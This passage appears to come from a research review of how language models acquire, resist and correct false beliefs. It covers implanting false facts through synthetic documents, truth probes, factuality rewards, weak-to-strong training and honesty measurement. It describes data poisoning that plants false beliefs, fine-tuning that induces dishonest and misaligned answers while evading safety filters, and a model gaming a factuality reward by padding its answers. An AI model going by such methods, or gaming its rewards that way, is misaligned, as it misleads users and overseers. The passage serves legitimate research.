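However, some of the challenges were weak. In the published debate about Kansas, Claude mainly argued that a vote of 52 to 48 per cent was too close to have changed the law immediately, but a narrow majority can change a law. The decisive objection was that 59 per cent of voters had rejected the amendment. A model that keeps its claim against a weak challenge might still give it up when faced with a stronger argument.

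### Thinking for longer

To test longer reasoning, Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims, including the cake claim, in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They asked it to reason in up to 30 steps, to analyse the question more deeply, or to think for as long as a simulated working day. In another version, they forced it to use an exact number of tokens. In every version, they told the model to question its own knowledge and look for contradictions with other facts.

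None of these methods consistently reduced the number of false answers. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most about 10 per cent of cases. These changes were usually towards the truth when the claim was blatantly false, but usually away from it when the claim was more plausible.

In one answer about cakes, Qwen3-32B wrote that many recipes recommend 350°F. It compared that temperature with 450°F for nearly 1,000 tokens and still chose 450°F. It had therefore recalled the correct figure but gave it too little weight.

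Part of the explanation is that the model reasons with the same weights that the false documents changed. Those documents contained invented justifications for baking at 450°F, so thinking about the question could bring these up along with the real recipes. Slocum and colleagues also suspect that training models to reason, for instance on school mathematics problems, rewards them for finding mistakes in their working but not for questioning beliefs they hold firmly.

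Later work supports the distinction between reasoning more and reasoning better. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models. Training models to reason made them correct themselves and test hypotheses more often, but well-calibrated confidence was more closely associated with right answers than either behaviour. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, researchers tried to train models to recover from mistakes planted in their reasoning. Even when a model detected an error, it often repeated it.

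There is also some evidence that reasoning can weaken an implanted claim. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 on false claims, such as that Shakespeare was a businessman. The model gave the implanted answer every time when it replied directly, but only 88 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. The other 12 per cent of answers may not all have been correct, because reasoning can also lead to a different wrong answer.

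The Qwen3-32B experiment stopped at about 1,200 tokens, less than two pages of text, because the model only repeated itself beyond that. Models can now work on a problem for far longer. The result is good evidence that asking this 2025 model to reconsider was not enough to dislodge the false belief, but much weaker evidence about a model that can keep finding new considerations over many pages.

### Internal signs of truth and falsehood

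A model might repeat a claim while its internal activity still marks the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this by training truth probes on ordinary statements and applying them to the implanted claims. For most claims, the probes classified the implanted version as true and the original fact as false, but they did not do so for the most blatant falsehoods.

A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers had implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They trained new probes on these and on 20 topics they had not altered, testing each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes identified most of the false claims but failed on all five events dated after the end of the model's training data and on three of the five earlier events.

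Even if a probe can separate a false claim from true ones, the model may not disbelieve the claim. The synthetic documents often described their claims as surprising, and one of the stricter probes seems to have relied partly on activity related to whether something is normal or unusual. Still, for the less plausible claims, the model's internal activity contained information that could help identify the falsehood, even where its answers did not.

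### Why blatant falsehoods were more brittle

The inverse-cube law conflicts with much else that a model has learned. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Under the correct inverse-square law, a planet's year is proportional to its distance raised to the power 1.5, so Jupiter's year should last about 11.9 Earth years. Under an inverse-cube law, the year would be proportional to the square of the distance, so Jupiter's would last about 27 Earth years. A model that has learned the length of Jupiter's year can therefore detect the error without recalling the correct law. The Kansas vote has fewer such consequences, because most of what a model has learned about the United States would be the same whichever side had won.

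The number of conflicting facts matters because each one lowers the odds of the false claim. Suppose training has led a model to treat a false claim as 20 times as likely as the truth. While reasoning, the model recalls a fact that would be three times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true. If the model weighs the fact correctly, the odds in favour of the claim fall to 20/3, or about 6.7 to 1. Three independent facts of this kind would lower the odds to 20/27, making the truth more likely. With only one such fact, longer reasoning will not change the conclusion.

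A model can therefore correct a falsehood by reasoning only if it has related knowledge that conflicts with the falsehood and that the false documents have not also changed. Documents that discuss how a 450°F oven affects crusts, maintenance and safety rules can change what the model believes about those subjects, which might otherwise have exposed the claim. If the falsehood is about an event after the training data ends, the model may have no conflicting knowledge.

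But the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of related knowledge from that of how often the model had seen the truth. Cookbooks repeat 350°F so often that the cake claim could be hard to implant even if nothing else contradicted it. Slocum and colleagues found that, on most tests, the probability the original model gave to the false answer accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation in how well implanting worked, but that probability reflects both repetition and related knowledge.

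Warnings in the documents also had limited effect. The researchers added a notice to the top of every document saying that it was meant to make a model believe something false, and in one version they also listed the false details. These notices weakened the model's belief only in the blatant claims, although it could easily recognise the documents as false when asked about them. The model avoided the false belief across all grades only when it was trained on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that the claim was true. Without those instructions, it went back to giving the right answer.

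This suggests that labeling a claim false is a weak remedy if hundreds of words confidently asserting the claim follow. It does not show that articles debunking a myth teach models to believe it, because those articles usually argue for the truth throughout, while these documents argued for the falsehood after a short warning.

### False claims in the prompt

When a false claim appears only in the prompt, the model's weights still contain whatever it learned before. The model can use the claim to complete a task and then reject it when someone asks what is true. This makes a prompted falsehood much easier to correct than one learned in training, so success at correcting prompted falsehoods is weak evidence that a model can correct those it learned in training.

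Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used 80 false facts to measure how often Qwen3-8B treated prompted falsehoods as its own knowledge when it could reason before answering. The model went along with the false fact in 30 per cent of its answers, but it did so without attributing the fact to the prompt in only 8 per cent of all its answers.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for disbelief inside the model using a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words that the activity makes more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared while the model processed an answer that relied on the false fact. In the original model, this signal was well above its usual level. Document training on one false fact largely removed the signal for that fact, which the model might otherwise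 have used to correct itself, but left it in place for others.

The two methods of reading internal activity don't entirely agree. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, the standard truth probes often classified prompted falsehoods as true, even though the models gave them up when challenged. The experiments used different models and texts, so the results may not contradict each other, but neither method is a definitive test of belief.

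Training can also make a model rely more on claims in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each preceded by a system prompt stating the fact. They then gave it new false facts in the same format. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The new beliefs were still weaker than those produced by training on documents about a single fact, and the models gave them up more readily when a user twice said they were wrong.

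Detailed evidence in the prompt can also overcome a false claim learned in training. When Slocum and colleagues gave document-trained models a search result describing the truth in detail, many of the models dropped the implanted claim. But a search result describing the falsehood misled the original model about as effectively. The models were responding to how authoritative the text seemed, which corrects a false belief only if the text is right.

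### Implanted claims and ordinary misconceptions

In ordinary pretraining, a false claim is usually scattered among texts that contradict, refute or ignore it, and rarely appears in 40,000 consistent documents at the end of training. This could make an ordinary misconception easier to correct than an implanted one. But an error that nothing in the training text contradicts could be harder to correct, because the model may never have learned the truth, whereas Llama had learned the correct baking temperature before the researchers implanted the false one.

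Implanting a claim can also damage a model in ways that have little to do with that claim. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that training a finished chat model on documents can weaken its distinction between real and imaginary things. After training on documents about an unrelated hidden behaviour, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53 per cent chance of being real, up from 3 per cent. Such a model might accept a falsehood partly because it has become more credulous. Nutter and colleagues found that placing a special marker at the start of each document, as Slocum and colleagues did, greatly reduces this effect.

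To avoid the damage, Nutter and colleagues train the base model on the documents and transfer the change to the finished model:

new weights = chat model's weights + (base model's weights after document training − base model's original weights).

With five false facts in Qwen3-14B, this method avoided 73 per cent of the confusion about made-up things. The model scored 82 out of 100 for belief in the false facts, compared with 93 after ordinary document training. Because most of the belief remained without most of the confusion, general credulity is unlikely to explain implanted beliefs as a whole.

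The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Slocum and colleagues found that, among models of up to 72 billion weights, larger ones held implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. The method also worked well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In 2026, Nutter and colleagues used document training to make DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, treat invented things as real. These results give no sign that size alone protects a model, but the 2026 study did not test whether hours of careful reasoning could undo the training.

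Tian and Rizoiu tested something closer to ordinary misinformation, using real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The researchers mixed 100 passages from the posts into a larger body of training text and asked the resulting models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

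The models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts that produced the claim had not mentioned arson. Some answers no longer gave the false number but still described mass arrests, so checking only the number would have missed the error.

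## Fine-tuning on corrected answers

If training on false posts about bushfires can lead a model to generate text about mass arrests, training on correct answers should be able to remove a myth from a model's answers. Whether it does depends on how much of the myth must be removed.

### What could change about one myth

A model can learn to answer a question correctly and still repeat the falsehood in other contexts. Suppose a model repeats the claim that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, and a developer fine-tunes it on a thousand versions of the question, each answered "no". The model will now deny the claim when asked, but if it is told to write a pub quiz, it might still give the Wall as the only human structure visible from the Moon.

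Better training might change the belief as well. The model would then leave the Wall out of the quiz, and it could explain that the Wall is only a few metres wide, while the naked eye can only make out objects roughly a hundred kilometres across at that distance. But the same model could still say that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, because nothing in its training concerned goldfish. A model with a general tendency to prefer true answers would also answer correctly about myths that its training never mentioned. Even that model could keep the myth about the Wall if it had learned no evidence against it.

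Researchers who edit single facts in a model's weights have measured how changing one fact affects the model's other answers. For example, changing an athlete's team should also change facts that depend on the team, but not the athlete's nationality (*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, 2026). *SUIT* (2025) reports a test of three editing methods on 100 facts about well-known subjects. The edited models got only 19 to 26 per cent of the logical consequences right. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls these consequences the hardest part of the problem.

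### Supervised training and unfamiliar facts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict good answers, so the model is still imitating text, but the text is better chosen. However, training on more accurate text does not always make a model more accurate. *FLAME* (2024) reports an experiment in which a model wrote biographies with the help of retrieved documents. These biographies were more accurate than the ones it wrote unaided, but fine-tuning the model on them made it less accurate.

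In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 16,000 simple questions with correct answers, half of which the model already knew. They then tested it on other facts it had known before the fine-tuning. Its accuracy on these rose to 93 per cent as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it memorised the unfamiliar facts, even though those facts were true. When the training contained only familiar facts, accuracy ended at about 96 per cent.

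A model that makes mistakes about old facts after learning new ones might have run out of room for facts, or learned to answer whether or not it knows. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on invented places. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented place with a city-like name, was in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A lack of room or a habit of answering would have caused mistakes in both cases, so the main cause seems to be interference between facts that the model represents in similar ways.

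Penalizing the model for drifting from the probabilities of an earlier copy reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. But the penalty preserves the earlier copy's mistakes along with its correct answers.

Another remedy is to remove unfamiliar claims from the training answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split each answer into single claims and tested whether the base model could recall them. For each claim, they asked the model five differently worded questions and sampled two answers to each. They kept the claim if at least two questions produced a matching answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. Another model then rewrote the training answer without the rejected claims.

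On 500 requests for biographies, this method raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supported from 36.0 to 56.2 per cent. It reduces made-up claims largely by making the model say less. The number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and refusals rose from 4 to 252, mostly for people about whom the ordinary fine-tuned model had made things up.

The filter does little to correct myths. With it, the model scored 55.5 per cent on TruthfulQA, against 54.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that what they call a model's knowledge can include false beliefs. If the base model keeps answering that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a training answer that denies this will fail the recall test, and the filter will delete the correction.

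### Ranking answers by accuracy

Supervised training shows a model what to write but not what to avoid. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built such pairs without human raters:

1. A model writes ten short biographies of the same person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into single claims.
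3. A smaller model checks each claim against Wikipedia, and the share of supported claims becomes the biography's score.
4. In every pair of biographies, the one with the higher score counts as preferred.
5. The algorithm makes the preferred biography more likely relative to the rejected one.

The last step minimises the following loss for each pair, where both changes are measured from the original model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point:

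loss = −log σ(β × (change in log *p*(preferred) − change in log *p*(rejected))).

Tian and colleagues also tried a score that needs no reference text. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a model, and used the share of the most common answer as the score. If 12 of the 20 answers are that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris, that claim scores 0.6. Like other uses of repeated sampling, this method detects invented details but not myths. If all 20 answers are that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the myth gets a perfect score and the training strengthens it.

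With the best methods, a model with 7 billion weights made 58 per cent fewer errors in biographies than Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own fine-tuned model, and 40 per cent fewer in answers to medical questions. The conference version (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) gives reductions of 53 and 50 per cent. Only the scores based on Wikipedia led to both more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones.

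### Rewards for accurate answers

Reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model writes them, instead of using a fixed set of pairs. Answers in mathematics and code are easy to score, but accuracy there does not necessarily carry over to other subjects. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length. On questions that call for long factual answers, web searches supported 45 per cent of the claims by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 55 per cent of those by DeepSeek-V3. In the other pair, the reasoning model scored 13 percentage points lower. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code had neglected factual accuracy.

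They therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward for accuracy. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a larger model extracted the claims and checked them against Google results. The algorithm then made answers that scored above their group's average more likely. The full reward was

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × *W*,

where *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* the number that the search supported. *W* is 1 if a language model judged the answer better than the original model's and 0 if not. The numbers λ and μ set the weight of detail and relevance.

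| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Preference pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reward for accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reward for accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The most accurate model was also the least helpful, because it had learned to pad its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was answered that he was an immigration lawyer, then listed facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term lowered accuracy by a few points, but the judge preferred the resulting answers to the original model's slightly more than half the time.

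The test questions came from six collections separate from the training prompts, so the gain is evidence of a general tendency, at least to make claims that a search would support. It is less clear how much the training reduced popular myths, because the score doesn't distinguish them from other errors, such as invented dates. Training and final marking also relied on similar checkers, and no person checked the answers.

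The checker determines which errors such training can remove. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards both a correct final answer and each reasoning step that the supplied evidence supports. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids live searches by basing the reward on facts that the base model can state and that have passed a check. This takes fewer resources but helps less with facts that the model has wrong.

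### When the teacher is wrong too

All these methods assume that someone or something can recognise the right answer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested what happens when the teacher makes many mistakes. At OpenAI, they fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger base model on those labels, errors included. They measured the result as

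share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the large model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

On a range of language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on answers from a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap between the teacher's performance and that of the same model trained on correct answers. So the student was often right where its teacher was wrong, although it was trained only to agree with the teacher. When predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

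The student probably succeeds because pretraining has already given it ways of sorting statements, and the labels mainly indicate which of these to use. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60 per cent accuracy could reach 75 per cent after training on labels from a teacher with 70 per cent, and tries to explain the gain by how much the two models' knowledge differs.

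Burns and colleagues raised the share of the gap recovered on the language tasks to nearly 80 per cent by training the student partly on its own predictions. In the usual version, the target for each example is half the teacher's probability plus half the student's prediction, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose the teacher gives the claim about the Wall a 70 per cent chance of being true and the student classifies it as false. The target is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, so the training pushes the student towards "false" despite the teacher's label. But if the student classifies the myth as true and the teacher gives it only a 30 per cent chance, the target is 0.65, and the student keeps classifying it as true.

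### When the student copies the mistakes

With unlimited labels and perfect training, a student would reproduce its teacher exactly, but in practice it does so only partly. Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker teachers often improved early in training and then got worse, as they began to learn the teacher's errors. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, derived a similar pattern mathematically for simple networks with plenty of data, in which the student corrects wrong labels early on and further training can undo these corrections. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a student no larger than its teacher. With a limited number of labels, this student cannot reproduce the teacher exactly, even when it trains to the end.

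The kind of error matters as much as the amount of training. In Burns and colleagues' first experiments, students did better when the teacher's errors were hard to imitate, which agrees with Krestnikov's findings on random errors and consistent false rules. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simple statistical model, in which the student can filter out the teacher's noise, but what the teacher cannot represent limits what the student learns.

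Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers that rely on a misleading clue. In a standard example, a weak teacher that tells cows from camels may rely too much on the background, because most photographs show cows in pastures and camels in deserts. In their theory, untypical photographs, such as cows on sand, make up a share *a* of the teacher's training set and a share *b* of the photographs it labels for the student. If *a* and *b* are equal, the student always outperforms the teacher, given enough labels. If they differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink as (*a* − *b*)² grows, and it can vanish even with unlimited labels.

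A teacher that judges statements by how scholarly they sound could cause the same trouble, especially if it learned from encyclopedias and then labelled social media posts. Liu and colleagues' remedy is to train the student a second time, only on the examples it is most confident about. This consistently improved results on several image datasets. It should work less well when the student is confidently wrong about a myth.

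### Learning which labels to trust

Researchers can also discard the labels that are probably wrong before training the student. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity as it finished an answer, whether the answer was correct. They then kept only the labels that this network rated most likely to be correct. In one test, the teacher had 1 billion weights and answered 43.1 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly. A student with 13 billion weights scored 73.8 per cent before training and 74.7 per cent after training on randomly chosen labels from the teacher. Trained on the selected labels, it scored 80.9 per cent, almost the same as the 81.2 per cent it reached with correct labels.

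In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) use a program to predict whether the student knows the answer to a question. If the program predicts that it does, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on an adjusted version of the teacher's answer. On science questions, with a teacher that was right 64.7 per cent of the time, this raised the student's accuracy from 77.9 to 83.3 per cent. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy rose only from 65.9 to 68.6 per cent, while training on correct labels would have given 89.9 per cent.

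Both methods need people to supply correct answers to the training questions, but not to the new questions the methods are then applied to. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their network on a large set of exam questions with known answers and then applied it to other multiple-choice tests. It became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Lang and colleagues also used known answers to teach their program when the student was right.

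### Training a model against its own beliefs

A student model that overrules its teacher has resisted wrong labels. In November 2026, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues reported in *Knowingly Wrong* what can happen when a model learns wrong answers instead. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, in five grades of wrongness. In examples from a smaller model, the mildest grade put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and the worst had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

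The researchers then asked the models unrelated questions and had an automated judge look for misaligned answers, meaning answers that conflict with what developers and users want from a model, such as harmful or dishonest ones. After training on the mildest errors in mathematics, 4 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with more than 60 per cent after training on the worst. The models' general abilities hardly suffered, and the training had changed their answers more than their knowledge. They now gave wrong answers to new questions in the subject they had trained on, but when they had to choose from a list, they still gave the true answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

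A second experiment changed one fact at a time, such as the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. To produce the training answers, the researchers either told a model to answer incorrectly and never admit it, or described a world in which the false result was true and told the model that it knew this. They removed these instructions from the training data, leaving only the questions and answers. All the fine-tuned models stated the false result. Models gave more misaligned answers when a truth probe still favoured the real result, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The answers written from within the imagined world did less harm for 11 of the 12 facts.

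Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the conflict between statement and belief seems to cause the misalignment. Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuned models picked up some of a deliberate liar's manner. One set of answers came from a model instructed to mislead, and a simple classifier that counts words could distinguish it from the other set. The experiments covered only the Qwen and Gemma families and one fine-tuning method, and did not include training on synthetic documents.

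False training data can do damage beyond teaching a model the falsehoods it contains, and it is hard to spot in advance. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any single-fact set, although it caught most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice that the researchers used for comparison.

The result may also matter for corrections. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a model can't distinguish a true update that contradicts what it has learned from a falsehood. They did not test such updates, so it is unknown whether a thousand bare denials of the myth about the Wall would have similar side effects. If so, it would be safer to train on texts that explain how narrow the Wall is and how far away the Moon is, because the model could then come to treat the correction as true.

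### Who does the correcting

When people write the correct answers used for fine-tuning, they do the correcting, and the model at most extends their corrections to related questions. When the model is trained with rewards instead, Wikipedia's editors or the people who write web pages supply the standard for judging its answers, but the model must sometimes produce the true answer before a reward can make it more common.

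A model deserves the most credit for a correction when it outperforms a weak teacher, since nobody gave it the right answer during fine-tuning. But Burns and colleagues warn that their student models had an advantage because the pretraining text already contained work by people far more capable than the small teacher. When a student rejects a wrong label, it may be drawing on that work. It has still corrected the teacher without anyone pointing out the mistake, but the correction depends on someone having written down the truth, or at least the facts from which it follows.

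## Honesty training and its limit

A correction that a model has learned from its training text is useful only if the model states it. Honesty training aims to make a model's statements match what it believes. This only requires some way of finding out what the model believes, whereas scoring answers against Wikipedia requires someone to have recorded the truth.

### Honest and truthful

A model is truthful when it says what is true, and honest when it says what it believes to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from the accuracy of a model's beliefs. For the claim that bats are blind, the model's belief can be accurate or inaccurate and its statement honest or dishonest, which gives four possible combinations.

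| What the model takes to be true | What it says | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bats can see | Bats can see | Yes | Yes |
| Bats can see | Bats are blind | No | No |
| Bats are blind | Bats are blind | Yes | No |
| Bats are blind | Bats can see | No | Yes |

A statement can be truthful but not honest. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gave the example of a creationist schoolteacher who does not believe in evolution but recognises that the scientific evidence supports it, and teaches it accurately out of duty. The pupils learn that modern humans evolved from earlier species. Lackey argued that they can gain this knowledge from the teacher even though the teacher does not have it.

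Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and that the speaker wants someone to accept as true. By that definition, the teacher may be lying when telling the class that humans evolved, although "biologists have found that humans evolved" would be honest and accurate. The lessons are accurate because the teacher follows the textbook. If a pupil asked about a fossil the textbook does not mention, the teacher might rely on personal belief and answer incorrectly.

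A fine-tuned model can be in the same position. If it has learned to deny that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon but still relies on the myth elsewhere, its denial is truthful but not honest. Training that only made this model more honest would make it assert the myth again.

### Reading truth from a model's internal activity

To find out whether a model is honest, researchers need evidence of what it takes to be true apart from what it says. A truth probe looks for this evidence in the model's internal activity. An influential early example comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They joined the questions in TruthfulQA to true and false answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, and ran each pair through LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta. At the last token, they recorded the output of each attention head, a component that carries information from one part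 of the text to another. For each head they then trained a probe of the form

probability that the answer is true = σ(θ · *x*),

where *x* is the list of numbers that the head produces, θ is a list of weights that the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probes trained on four fifths of the pairs and were tested on the rest. Many heads gave results no better than chance, but the best probe sorted 83.3 per cent of the answers correctly. Only about 32 per cent of the answers that the model wrote itself were truthful.

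Li and colleagues estimate the gap between what the model "knows" and what it says at 40 percentage points. That is probably too high, because someone guessing at random would classify about half of the ready-made answers correctly but would seldom produce a true one. Namjoo and colleagues also later showed that the wording of many TruthfulQA answers reveals whether they are true, and a probe could use the same clues.

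Better evidence came from changing the internal activity. Li and colleagues chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, while the model was writing, shifted the output of each head towards "true":

new output = old output + α × *s* × θ.

Here θ is the direction of the shift, *s* is how much the head's output normally varies in that direction, and α sets the strength. The best direction ran from the average activity for false answers to the average for true ones. In one comparison on LLaMA-7B, shifting in this direction raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 30.5 to 42.3 per cent, while a random direction gave 31.2. The direction therefore affects what the model says.

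With Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the combined score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. Some of the gain in truthfulness came from saying less. Vicuna, another fine-tuned version, went from 55.6 to 88.6 per cent truthful, but its combined score rose only from 51.5 to 74.0 per cent. The answer "I have no comment" became more common as the shift got stronger. For LLaMA-7B, putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked at least as well as the intervention.

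These probes learned from answers that people had marked as true or false. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and others published in 2022, needs no such labels. It presents each claim twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities *p* and *q* that minimise

loss = (*p* + *q* − 1)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second term keeps the probe from giving both a probability of one half. If the probe gives "bats are blind: yes" 0.1 and "bats are blind: no" 0.9, the loss is 0.01. If it gives each 0.5, the loss is 0.25. Swapping 0.1 and 0.9 leaves the loss unchanged, so it can't show which answer is true, and Li and colleagues used labels to decide. Shifting activity along the resulting direction raised the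 combined score only to 33.4 per cent. Canavan and colleagues found that label-free methods can also pick out political leaning instead of truth.

### Whether models believe the characters they play

Even a probe trained on correct labels may measure something that usually accompanies truth, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in print. Probes also rated many implanted falsehoods as true, which could mean that the model believed them or that they had become familiar. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) acknowledge in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that their probes might track likelihood or coherence, so they also tested behaviour.

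They had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. They also wrote 120 false statements that the character would have rejected, on the same topics. On their probe's scale, 0 was the average score of ordinary false statements and 1 was the average score of true ones.

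In the behavioural tests, the model had just asserted the false claim in character. The researchers then either challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
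| Longer training on the character's values and outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models in the last row showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of harmful answer makes a model behave badly on other subjects too. Their tests used different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so their results are not strictly comparable with those in the other rows.

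The model trained on 300 answers played its characters convincingly. When challenged, it stood by 65 per cent of the statements that are true today and that its character would also have accepted, but only 14 per cent of the character's false beliefs. It often took back the false claim while still in character. Instructing a model to play a character, without any training, also changed the probe scores little. So when a model plays a Victorian naturalist, a mild challenge can often bring out a correction that it had held back to stay in the role.

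The longer training changed the model more deeply, raising the scores of the characters' false beliefs and making the model deny more facts discovered after the characters' time. A model changed this way may have less of the truth left for honesty training to bring out.

Probe scores broadly matched the models' behaviour, but not closely enough to be conclusive for individual claims. Models stood by about 7 per cent of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above. Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents truth, so Sturgeon and colleagues had to train a new probe for each fine-tuned model. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain text worked well on chat text in a late layer, but did no better than chance in some middle layers.

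### Rewards for admitting ignorance

An honest model should also say when it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, which would produce a model that makes errors like this even if the training text contained none. In a simplified setting with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they prove that the base model's error rate will be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once is a good estimate of how often something new will turn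 up. When a base model is given a new name, it will usually make up a date.

Later training could teach the model to decline to answer, but the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. On the nine, a guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while declining scores nothing. Developers who choose models by these scores will therefore favour models that guess.

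Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a mistake costs three points, so a model that is 60 per cent sure would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering and should decline.

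The scoring method can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone. Giving a point for each right answer and subtracting a point for each wrong one would put the newer model ahead, with −4 per hundred questions against −51.

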